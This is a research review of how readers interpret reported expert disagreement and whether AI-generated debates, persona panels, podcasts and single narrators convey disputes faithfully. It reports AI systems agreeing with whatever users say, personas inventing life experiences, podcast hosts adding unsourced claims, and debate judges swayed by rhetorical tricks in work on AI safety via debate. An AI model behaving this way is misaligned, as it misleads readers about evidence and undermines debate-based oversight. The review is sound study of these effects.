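*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) treats each model like a respondent in an expert survey instead of having the models debate. A panel of nine models from eight laboratories places political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to 10, such as how far a party supports the existing constitutional order. The published data preserve the models' disagreements. If a scale doesn't apply to a party, the panel leaves the entry blank, because a zero would wrongly describe the party as centrist.

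The widest split concerned parties at a moment of constitutional upheaval. The models agreed on the facts, but some took "the regime" to mean the order a party had toppled and others took it to mean the order the party now defended. An average would hide this split. Gara found that about two-thirds of the widest disagreements came from differences of interpretation like this one. A report based on the panel could explain both readings, whereas a debate that ended in agreement might have lost one of them.

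Overall, the models agreed closely, scoring about 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Gara warns that this agreement shows only that the ratings are reproducible, since the models may share a bias. In an early pilot, ratings of the same parties changed more when one model worked from cited documents than when a different model did the rating. No human experts have yet checked the panel's ratings.

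The same limit applies whenever models vote, debate or rate. Three models might split over superconductivity because of a random choice of words, or agree because they all learned from the same few papers, and neither result shows how many physicists hold each view. A split among models is a good reason to look for a dispute that a single answer would have missed, but the positions in the account, and the support for each, have to come from the experts.

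## What readers conclude from reports of disagreement

An account can give the right positions and numbers and still leave readers with the wrong impression. Psychologists have studied this mostly with short texts that people wrote or edited, such as news articles. Their experiments test whether quoting both sides makes experts seem more divided than they are, and whether readers trust a source less when it admits doubt or disagreement.

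### One comment from each side

Some news organisations try to avoid false balance by quoting both sides and saying which one most experts support. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this remedy under favourable conditions by giving readers exact figures.

The figures came from earlier polls of the panel of US economists that the Clark Center later asked about AI and unemployment. Koehler chose two statements on which the panel largely agreed and two on which it was divided:

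| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

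Each of the 393 participants saw one statement and its percentages. One of the two groups also read a comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. On the carbon tax, the supporter called the case "as clear as economics gets", while the critic argued that a sufficient tax was not feasible worldwide.

Participants then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen panelists would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 similar economists would agree with the statement. The percentages were enough to answer the last two questions. For the carbon tax:

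> chance that two panelists share an opinion = 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 0.87

The same calculation gives about 0.35 for the minimum wage. A careful reader therefore had no reason to let the comments affect these answers.

But the comments did affect people's impressions. Those who read them distinguished less sharply between the statements with strong agreement and the divided ones. Nearly all of the difference came from the carbon tax and taxi fares, where the comments made the economists seem less united than they were. On those two issues, people who had read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The order in which the percentages and comments appeared made no difference to perceived agreement.

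The effect was not statistically significant for the prediction about 20 more economists, the question closest to just reading the table. Some readers may have understood the figures and still felt that the experts were divided.

Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, then estimated the film's overall score out of 100. Adding excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews made participants slightly worse at telling good films from mediocre ones. In the first experiment, they gave good films an average estimate of 88.4 with the excerpts and 90.0 without them.

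The effect was largest in the third experiment, where participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score. This suggests that opposing quotations do more harm when readers pay attention to them, as they probably do in a news article. After seeing all ten films, participants who had read the opposing excerpts also thought the critics agreed less in general. Someone who reads many reports with one quotation from each side might similarly conclude that experts in a field rarely agree.

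The experiments don't show why this happens, but Koehler suggests several explanations. Readers may give a dissenting comment too much weight even when they know that someone chose it because it dissents. Seeing one person on each side may make them picture two camps of similar size. Or the conflict may make them feel generally uncertain. If readers picture two equal camps, quoting more people from the larger camp should help. If the conflict makes them uncertain, it may be better to remind them that the writer deliberately chose people who disagree.

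### Stating where most experts stand

A weight-of-evidence statement identifies the view with the most support from experts or the evidence. Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested such statements in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus, even when they also read the consensus view, and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. When people then read a weight-of-evidence statement, their estimates of the consensus rose instead, as did their own belief in climate change.

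In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp says that people use the consensus view if someone reminds them of it. This is more encouraging than Koehler's finding that opposing comments distort the impressions even of people who have exact percentages.

Both findings could be right, because a weight-of-evidence statement can more than reverse the effect of a contrarian article and still leave readers with a lower estimate of agreement than if they had seen only the statement. In a hypothetical case, readers initially think that 80% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. A contrarian article lowers their estimate to 70%, and the statement then raises it to 90%. Readers who saw only the statement might have said 95%. Koehler's design could detect this kind of difference because everyone saw the percentages and only some people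 saw the comments.

A broadcaster can also try to show the weight of opinion by inviting more guests from the majority. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested this in three experiments with 887 people. Participants watched a mock television discussion about a vaccine against a fictitious disease. The guests were either three supporters and three deniers of the science, or five supporters and one denier.

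The researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the deniers reduced the damage they did to viewers' attitudes, even when every guest spoke, but warning viewers about false balance beforehand did reduce it. They caution that this may hold only for highly educated people, such as the students they tested. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a written report can convey how much support each position has just by giving the majority more space. Stating the proportions as well seems safer.

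Many other experiments have tested statements of consensus without an opposing view. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 of them, most about climate change. Reading one message raised people's estimates of the consensus by 0.55 standard deviations but their own belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12. If the answers follow a normal distribution, the average person who read a message gave a higher estimate of the consensus than about 71% of those who didn't, but held a more accurate belief than only about 55%.

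The larger effect is more relevant to an account of a dispute, because readers should learn from the account what experts think, and they can do that without agreeing. But the results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a slight fall in perceived consensus to a very large rise.

A reported level of consensus also depends on how it was measured. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* describes a survey in which only 78% of scientists in Argentina agreed that a virus causes COVID-19. The researchers suspected that the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" was partly responsible. When they asked instead whether scientific evidence shows that a virus is the cause, agreement was above 99%. Only 143 of the 577 scientists they contacted answered the second survey, but it is hard to believe that a fifth of the country's scientists doubted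 that a virus causes the disease. A report that gives a percentage should therefore include the question the experts were asked.

### Disagreement and trust

Writers may leave out a disagreement because they fear that admitting it will make readers trust them less. An early review, *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020), gave some support for this fear. Most of the negative effects in the 68 experiments it examined came from describing uncertainty as disagreement or conflict, which never had a positive effect. None came from giving a probability or a range of error.

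In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) later estimated the average size of such effects from 43 articles. They treated expert disagreement or conflicting evidence, gaps in knowledge, and imprecise measurement as separate types of uncertainty. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and asterisks mark those the researchers considered statistically significant.

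| Outcome | Disagreement | Gaps in knowledge | Imprecise measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the matter seems | 0.41* | 0.29* | 0.13* |
| Credibility | −0.08 | 0.09* | −0.06 |
| Attitude to the subject | −0.12* | −0.05 | −0.15* |
| Intention to act | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

Disagreement had its largest effect on how uncertain the matter seemed, and a report should convey that uncertainty when experts really are divided. It also made attitudes slightly less favourable. Its effect on credibility wasn't significant, but the two effects (−0.08 and −0.12) are close enough that chance could explain the difference, so the table is weak evidence that disagreement damages attitudes but not credibility.

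In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies of whether people trust a source less when it communicates uncertainty. They found no overall effect. Twenty-three of the studies had found no effect individually.

These two meta-analyses conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different outcomes. Suppose an article reports that experts disagree about whether a new drug works. A reader might become less keen on the drug but trust the article as much as before. Guo and colleagues' measure of attitudes would show a fall, but the measure of trust in the source would show no change. If the disagreement is real, this reader has responded sensibly, without losing trust in the source.

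The average covers other kinds of uncertainty too, so the absence of an overall effect doesn't rule out a small negative effect from disagreement in particular. Many of the studies also had weak controls. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), a summary of the paper, the text that was meant to express no uncertainty did express some in 18 of the 28 experiments, for example by using the word "maybe". This would make a real effect harder to detect. The result was the same in the seven studies without major flaws, but seven studies could easily miss a small effect. Almost all the experiments used fictitious texts, so they can't show what happens to a source that readers have relied on for years.

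### Trust when the evidence changes

Readers may lose more trust if a report leaves out uncertainty and they later learn that the matter was less settled than they had been told. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes a randomised trial with two versions of an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. One gave a single figure for the vaccine's effectiveness, and the other gave a range and explained the uncertainty. Participants then learned that the vaccine was less effective than the announcement had stated. According to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, trust in the government representative generally fell, but it fell less among people who had received the version that explained the uncertainty.

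In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from an experiment with 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced that a new vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle, and the finding later changed. Communicating uncertainty at the start protected the authority against a loss of trust.

Both experiments involved new evidence, not a dispute among experts. But a reader who gets a forced verdict may well come across the other side later. The vaccine trial's researchers advise communicators to consider whether people are likely to encounter differing opinions. If they are, mentioning the uncertainty early could prevent trouble.

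### What readers already believe

An average effect near zero can result from opposite reactions that cancel out. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found opposite reactions in two experiments with 601 and 1,001 Americans, reported in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*.

In the first experiment, participants rated how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. They then read that the vaccines either were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis. Only some versions mentioned uncertainty about the finding. The second experiment used the same design, with evidence about whether hurricanes had become more frequent in the United States.

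When the text mentioned no uncertainty, people trusted evidence much more if it fitted what they already believed. Mentioning uncertainty weakened this pattern in the first experiment and almost removed it in the second. For trust in the information about hurricanes, the published results imply roughly:

> effect of mentioning uncertainty = 0.02 − 0.40 × fit with prior belief

Mentioning uncertainty lowered trust by 0.38 standard deviations for someone whose beliefs fitted the evidence one standard deviation better than average, and raised it by 0.42 standard deviations for someone whose beliefs fitted one standard deviation worse than average. It made almost no difference for someone whose beliefs fitted the evidence about as well as average.

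Readers sometimes trusted information less but were still influenced by it. Among people who thought vaccines were safe, those who read that the finding of no link was uncertain trusted the information less than those who read the finding without the uncertainty, but they were also more likely to believe there was a link. They had taken in the uncertainty even though they disliked the message, so the experiments give little reason to think that readers simply ignore unwelcome qualifications.

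The researchers found no evidence that mentioning uncertainty polarised people. But they cite an earlier study in which reading about scientific disagreement over vaccines made supporters think vaccines were more effective and opponents think they were less effective. The results may differ because the researchers' own texts described uncertain findings rather than disagreement between experts.

Readers may also differ in how much uncertainty they tolerate. In *Too sure or not sure enough?*, Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) used articles about brain imaging, a subject without strong political associations. They suggest that knowledgeable readers' trust may depend on whether scientists express as much uncertainty as those readers are comfortable with.

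### Who is disagreeing

A faithful account identifies who holds each view and any relevant expertise or financial interest they have. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested how readers use this information. In three experiments, participants read 16 articles of about 50 words each, based on real headlines from *Nature* and *Science*. Each article reported a scientist's claim and added that another expert considered such findings debatable.

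The critic had either relevant expertise or expertise in another field. For a claim about birds that fly higher on moonlit nights, for example, the critic was either an evolutionary ecologist or a microbiologist. Some critics also had a vested interest, such as working for a company that made weight-loss pills. Participants rated their belief in the original claim from 0 to 10:

| Participants | Critic had relevant expertise | Critic was from another field |
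|---|---|---|
| 105 psychology students | 5.54 | 6.19 |
| 110 people from many countries | 5.94 | 6.24 |
| 105 Australians | 6.37 | 6.83 |

All three groups gave more weight to a relevant expert, though the differences were modest. Vested interests mattered less. The students believed the claim slightly more when the critic had a vested interest, but the other two groups showed no detectable difference in belief.

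The Australians did notice these interests. Their average trust in the critic fell from 4.95 to 3.96 when the critic had one, but they didn't become more confident in the claim the critic had attacked. Telling readers that Amodei runs an AI company may similarly affect their opinion of him more than their opinion of the warning about jobs.

Every article included a critic, so the experiments can't show how much the criticism reduced belief. The critics also gave no reasons. Readers of a real dispute would have arguments to assess, and might then rely less on credentials.

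### When the question really is open

Most experiments on false balance use settled questions, where any fall in perceived consensus is an error. When experts are divided, readers can also overestimate agreement. Results on climate change and vaccines therefore don't show how to report an open question, although a few of the experiments give some guidance.

The most direct evidence comes from Koehler's statements on automation and the minimum wage, which divided experts. Comments from both sides hardly changed how much agreement people saw on them. This suggests that a report can quote opposing experts on an evenly divided question without making the division look much larger, at least if it also gives the percentages. But Koehler tested only near-unanimous and fairly even splits. Many disputes fall in between, with perhaps 70% of experts on one side, and these experiments don't show how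 much a pair of opposing quotations would distort readers' impressions of them.

In the economists' poll on AI and unemployment, about two-thirds of the panel were uncertain. Koehler quoted only people who agreed or disagreed, even though 35% of the panel were uncertain about automation. A report on the AI poll that did the same would leave out the largest group. If readers picture two camps after seeing two quotations, they could miss that most of the economists belonged to neither. Quoting an uncertain economist, with the reasons for the uncertainty, might prevent this, but Koehler didn't test it.

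The way a report describes an open question can also affect trust. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* discusses a study in which half the experts said that research linked aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and the other half denied it. Readers tended to find sources less credible and trustworthy when the experts disagreed like this than when they all agreed that the matter was uncertain.

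The second description would be false if each half of the experts were confident in its own view, so a writer can't use it every time. Describing such a split accurately may slightly reduce readers' trust.

Some public disputes combine an open scientific question with a political argument. In September 2025, President Trump warned against taking paracetamol during pregnancy. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the evidence and how it was communicated, criticises news reports that presented the president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. Some clinical uncertainty about the drug remains, so a report should describe what researchers disagree about and separately explain how far the president's claims went beyond the evidence.

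Researchers could test reports of open questions with real polls of experts that range from near-unanimous to evenly divided. Each participant would read a report of one poll and then divide 100 imaginary experts among the positions, including "uncertain". Comparing these answers with the poll would show whether readers overestimate or underestimate the disagreement. Koehler's film experiments were similar in that each film had a real overall score to compare with people's estimates. The opposing excerpts made those estimates significantly less accurate in the first experiment, but not in the other two.

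## Whether AI debates and panels help readers judge

In most of the texts in those experiments, one author described both sides. An AI system can instead write a debate, a panel discussion or a podcast in which each position has its own speaker. These formats may help readers see how each side answers the other, but they may also make one model's output look like several independent opinions.

### What each format shows

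Suppose a reader wants to know whether AI will raise unemployment. Two advocates could show each side's best arguments and replies. But they would leave out the uncertain majority in the Clark Center's poll, and equal time would make the other economists seem evenly split. The other formats have different strengths and gaps:

| Format | What readers can see | What readers may miss |
|---|---|---|
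| Two advocates | How each side answers the other | Uncertain experts, and how many experts each side has |
| Panel of personas | More than two positions | Whether any real expert holds the views a persona expresses |
| Dialogue with a moderator | Which objections still need an answer | The moderator's choice of speakers and topics |
| Audio conversation | The argument in a familiar, easy form | The sources, which are hard to check while listening |
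| One narrator who attributes positions | Names, sources and expert counts | How well each side copes with a direct challenge |

In every format but the last, readers may also miss that one model wrote all the parts.

The rules of a panel can also give a false impression of how much support each view has. In *OpenIIR* (2026), a platform for simulated discussions, a language model moderates and decides who speaks next and about what. Each persona can write only a limited amount, which stops any one of them from dominating, but these limits don't reflect how many experts hold each view. A more useful feature is the map of the argument, which marks whether each new claim supports, counters, refines or questions an earlier one. Readers could use it to find objections that nobody answered, which is one of the things Goldman advises laypeople to look for.

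### Two advocates or one adviser

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed human test of AI debate, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. Participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones.

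Participants first judged a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate format, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and participants could question either copy. In the comparison format, a single copy argued for one answer, which was correct about half the time. Participants then judged the claim again. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each format.

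| Result | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all participants | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Accuracy, mainstream participants | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Accuracy, sceptical participants | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Shift in confidence towards the truth, mainstream | +15.3 points | −12.6 points |
| Shift in confidence towards the truth, sceptical | +14.6 points | +6.9 points |
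| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.335 |

Participants were more accurate overall after a debate than after sessions with a single adviser, mainly because the adviser made mainstream participants less accurate. Mainstream participants abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with the adviser and 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between the two formats could be due to chance.

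The Brier score measures calibration, or how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. It is the average squared gap between their confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. On the usual version of the score, someone who always reported 50% confidence would get 0.25. Participants scored slightly better than this after a debate and clearly worse after hearing one adviser, though they were overconfident in both formats.

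The comparison depends heavily on how often the adviser is right. The published results imply that participants were correct 84% of the time after hearing a correct adviser and 37% of the time after hearing a wrong one. If p is the chance that the adviser is right:

> accuracy with one adviser = 0.84 × p + 0.37 × (1 − p)

This equals the 70% accuracy of debate when p is about 0.7, so an adviser that was right more often than that might have helped these participants more than a debate did. The estimate is rough, because people who knew the adviser's record might have trusted it more or less than these participants did.

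All the claims had known answers, so the researchers could measure whether people moved towards the truth. They couldn't do that for a question that experts haven't settled. If a debate about AI and unemployment moved readers 15 points towards one side, it might only have pushed them to pick a side on an open question. The experiment also didn't ask participants how many experts held each view, so it shows that debate can help people judge a factual claim, but not that it gives them an accurate picture of a dispute.

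### When the model is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler format with a more reliable model. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a model that they knew was right most of the time. It answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants first read prepared arguments for both answers.

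The arguments brought no clear overall benefit. Final accuracy was 73% with them and 69% without, and the improvement over people's first answers didn't differ significantly between the groups. The model alone scored 75%. People who had read both arguments did do better when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Their calibration was worse, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329. (These scores seem to be on a different scale from those of Rahman and colleagues.)

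Reading both arguments made people warier of the model. On average, talking to it multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 2.9 if they had read the arguments and 5.0 if they hadn't. Warier people put less trust in the model's right answers as well as its wrong ones. With a model that is right three times in four, the harm and the benefit could roughly cancel out, which fits the estimate from the debate experiment.

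The participants read one argument for each answer, with no rebuttals. This might explain why they gained less than people who watched a debate, but the adviser's reliability also differed between the experiments, so the comparison can't isolate the value of rebuttal.

Arguments on both sides may also help readers remember a dispute without making their verdicts more accurate. *ArguMentor* (Pitre and Luther, 2024) placed AI-written counter-arguments next to the claims in newspaper opinion pieces. The 24 participants came up with more arguments and counter-arguments with it than with the comparison version. This is closer to what a faithful account should achieve, although the study was small and the counter-arguments came from a model, not from people known to hold those views.

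### More voices with the same arguments

Adding speakers can influence people even when it adds no evidence. In an experiment reported in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 or 93 people (the paper gives both counts) discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. All the agents took the same side and the arguments were the same in every group, so the only difference was how many agents the arguments were divided among.

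When the agents disagreed with a participant, three agents moved opinions 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale, while with one agent opinions moved 0.16 points the other way. Five agents didn't produce a significantly larger shift than one, but they made people feel more pressure to agree, and one participant compared them to a high school clique. On self-driving cars, the average pressure rating was 3.8 out of 7 with five agents and 3.1 with one.

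Participants didn't rate larger groups of agents as more informative. They seem to have recognised that repetition wasn't evidence but still felt pressure to agree. The researchers suggest that five agents pushed so hard that some people resisted, but they didn't test this. When the agents agreed with participants, groups of five made participants' opinions more extreme than groups of three did.

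More advisers can help if they make different mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions about strangers' incomes, reoffending and dating choices. They received advice from one, three or five simple prediction programs, each with an explanation written by GPT-4o. Each program was right on exactly 70% of cases. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right this often:

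> 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

For five, the figure would be 0.84. The programs had learned from the same data, so their errors probably overlapped and the real figures would be lower.

People were more accurate with a panel of three programs than with one on the income task (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and the dating task, but not significantly so on the reoffending task. A panel of five was not significantly better than one program on any task. When all three programs were wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21–42% of the time, depending on the task. This rose to 60–75% when one program disagreed with a wrong majority. But dissent also made people less likely to follow the majority when it was right.

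With five programs, a single dissenter made people significantly less likely to switch to the majority's answer on two of the three tasks. A 3–2 split lowered people's confidence on two tasks without improving their accuracy, which Tsuchiya and Baba interpret as confusion. Confusion is a problem on these tasks because each question has an answer, but lower confidence may be the right response when experts are split three to two on an open question.

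In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams advised by two AI assistants changed their answers more readily when the assistants agreed, and were more likely to ignore good advice when the assistants disagreed.

### Personas and podcasts

Personas can make a discussion feel varied without representing anyone. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) instructs its AI panelists to bring up "your own lived experiences", including work, family and hobbies. A model has no family or hobbies, so it has to invent these examples. A reader who finds one persuasive may treat it as testimony, even though it isn't evidence of anyone's experience.

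Giving AI panelists different labels doesn't guarantee that they'll take different positions either. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people discussed ethics with other people and with AI agents that were supposed to argue from care, duty or practicality. Participants rated the agents' contributions below those of their human peers and saw no significant differences between the three personas. The agents seemed to agree with every opinion a person offered. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people debated a chatbot that had been told to hold an opinion, and its position moved steadily towards theirs. An AI panelist that readers can talk to may therefore concede points that no expert on its side would.

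Users often like panels. In a study of *AgentPanel* (2026), a forum where AI agents discuss research questions, 20 participants rated the diversity of the answers highly. One said the format exposed them to lines of thought an ordinary assistant might not reach. These ratings show that a panel can be useful for exploring a question, but not that the participants learned which positions real researchers hold.

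Tsuchiya and Baba separately tested the effect of a panel's presentation by comparing three advisers that had faces, names and a conversational tone with three plain ones. Neither accuracy nor reliance on the advice changed significantly. This is mildly reassuring about names and faces, but the experiment didn't include invented credentials or life stories.

Generated audio has had much less testing. Google's NotebookLM introduced conversations between two AI hosts, generated from a user's own documents, in September 2024, according to *AI-generated podcasts* (2025). The hosts may add material that isn't in those documents. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) gives an example in which the hosts discussed a 2017 research paper and mentioned ChatGPT, which didn't exist until years later, as part of its legacy. The remark is true, but a listener could easily think it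 came from the paper.

In a podcast about a dispute, a similar addition could attribute an argument to an expert who never made it. A more basic weakness is that the two hosts needn't represent the two sides of the dispute. Nobody seems to have tested what listeners conclude from such a podcast about who believes what or how many experts agree.

### Advocates who aren't equally matched

A debate is a fair test of two positions only if both advocates argue equally well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether AI models do so on 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They recorded which side each of four models chose consistently and treated that as the model's belief. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides, and a fifth model picked the winners.

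All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had chosen. So if one model writes both sides of a debate, its hidden leaning may make one side more persuasive. Using different models can create another imbalance, since the strongest, OpenAI's o3, won more than 70% of its debates.

Oddly, when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those a model had written against its own choice as clearer and more relevant. Checking that both sides' arguments are well written may therefore not show which side will win.

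Speaking order also mattered. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often in five of the six model pairings. The second speaker can answer everything the first has said and also gets the last word.

A model judged these debates, so people might have chosen differently. The judge usually picked the same side no matter who was debating, which suggests that its own leaning decided many verdicts. In the COVID-19 experiment, model judges agreed with the human participants in only 52–68% of sessions, and chance agreement would be about 50%. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared 391 people with models that stood in for them, given the same profiles and information, and found that the models poorly imitated how people changed their opinions.

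In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 human judges each read one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a presentation trick: an early anchor, extra length, a logical fallacy or needless jargon.

The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, about half the gap between the first speaker's win rate when it used a trick (67%) and when its opponent did (50%). None of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself. The researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one of six model judges, so an ordinary bad argument may have less influence. The longer versions contained an extra supporting reason, which a reader could sensibly take into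 account.

People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This looks like the opposite of the order effect in the model-judged debates, but speaking order may not be the cause. The experiment used only four stories, each always with the same speaking order, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier. Finding out would require a test that reverses the order within each story.

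Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a trick. Those who did were less likely to choose that side. Teaching readers what to look for may help, but a format that depends on them noticing a slanted argument will fail for most of them.

### The weaknesses of a single narrator

Using a single narrator avoids the contest between unequal advocates but gives that narrator more control. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found that people who read an AI summary ended up closer to its position on a debated issue than people who saw no summary. Attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

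A narrator can also leave out minority positions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries of public opinion tended to under-represent them. Giving each view a separate speaker would make such an omission easier to notice, but only if the system had found the view.

Readers may not recognise which position a single answer takes. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. But a surprising number of people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. A narrator who attributes several positions should therefore state each one plainly before qualifying it. One advantage of a debate is that clear speaker labels could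 help readers recognise each position.

### Which features to combine

No experiment has compared all five formats on the same open dispute. The existing studies support some features more directly than others:

| Feature | What experiments show | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Expert counts taken from a survey | Opposing comments can still distort impressions when readers have exact figures | Counts should help readers of a debate more than no counts |
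| Named, real sources | Readers give more weight to critics with relevant expertise | Real names should help more than invented experts |
| Rebuttal | Debates that included it beat a single adviser that was right half the time | Rebuttal itself caused part of the gain |
| Equal airtime | Outnumbering science deniers on a panel didn't reduce their influence | Equal time makes unequal support look equal |
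| Invented personas | Names and faces alone didn't change accuracy | Invented experience and credentials mislead readers |
| Extra speakers on one side | They can increase social pressure without adding arguments | Readers may mistake them for wider expert support |

The most promising design seems to be a narrator who reports a short exchange between real experts. For AI and unemployment, the narrator would begin with the Clark Center's poll figures, including the majority who were uncertain. The model would take these figures from the poll before writing any arguments, so a persuasive speaker couldn't change them. The narrator would then give the alarmed economists' case, the patient economists' objection about slow adoption, and any reply the alarmed economists have actually made, with a source for each.

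If nobody has published a reply, the model could write one and label it as its own. Readers would then see how the argument might continue without mistaking the model's reply for evidence of what experts think.
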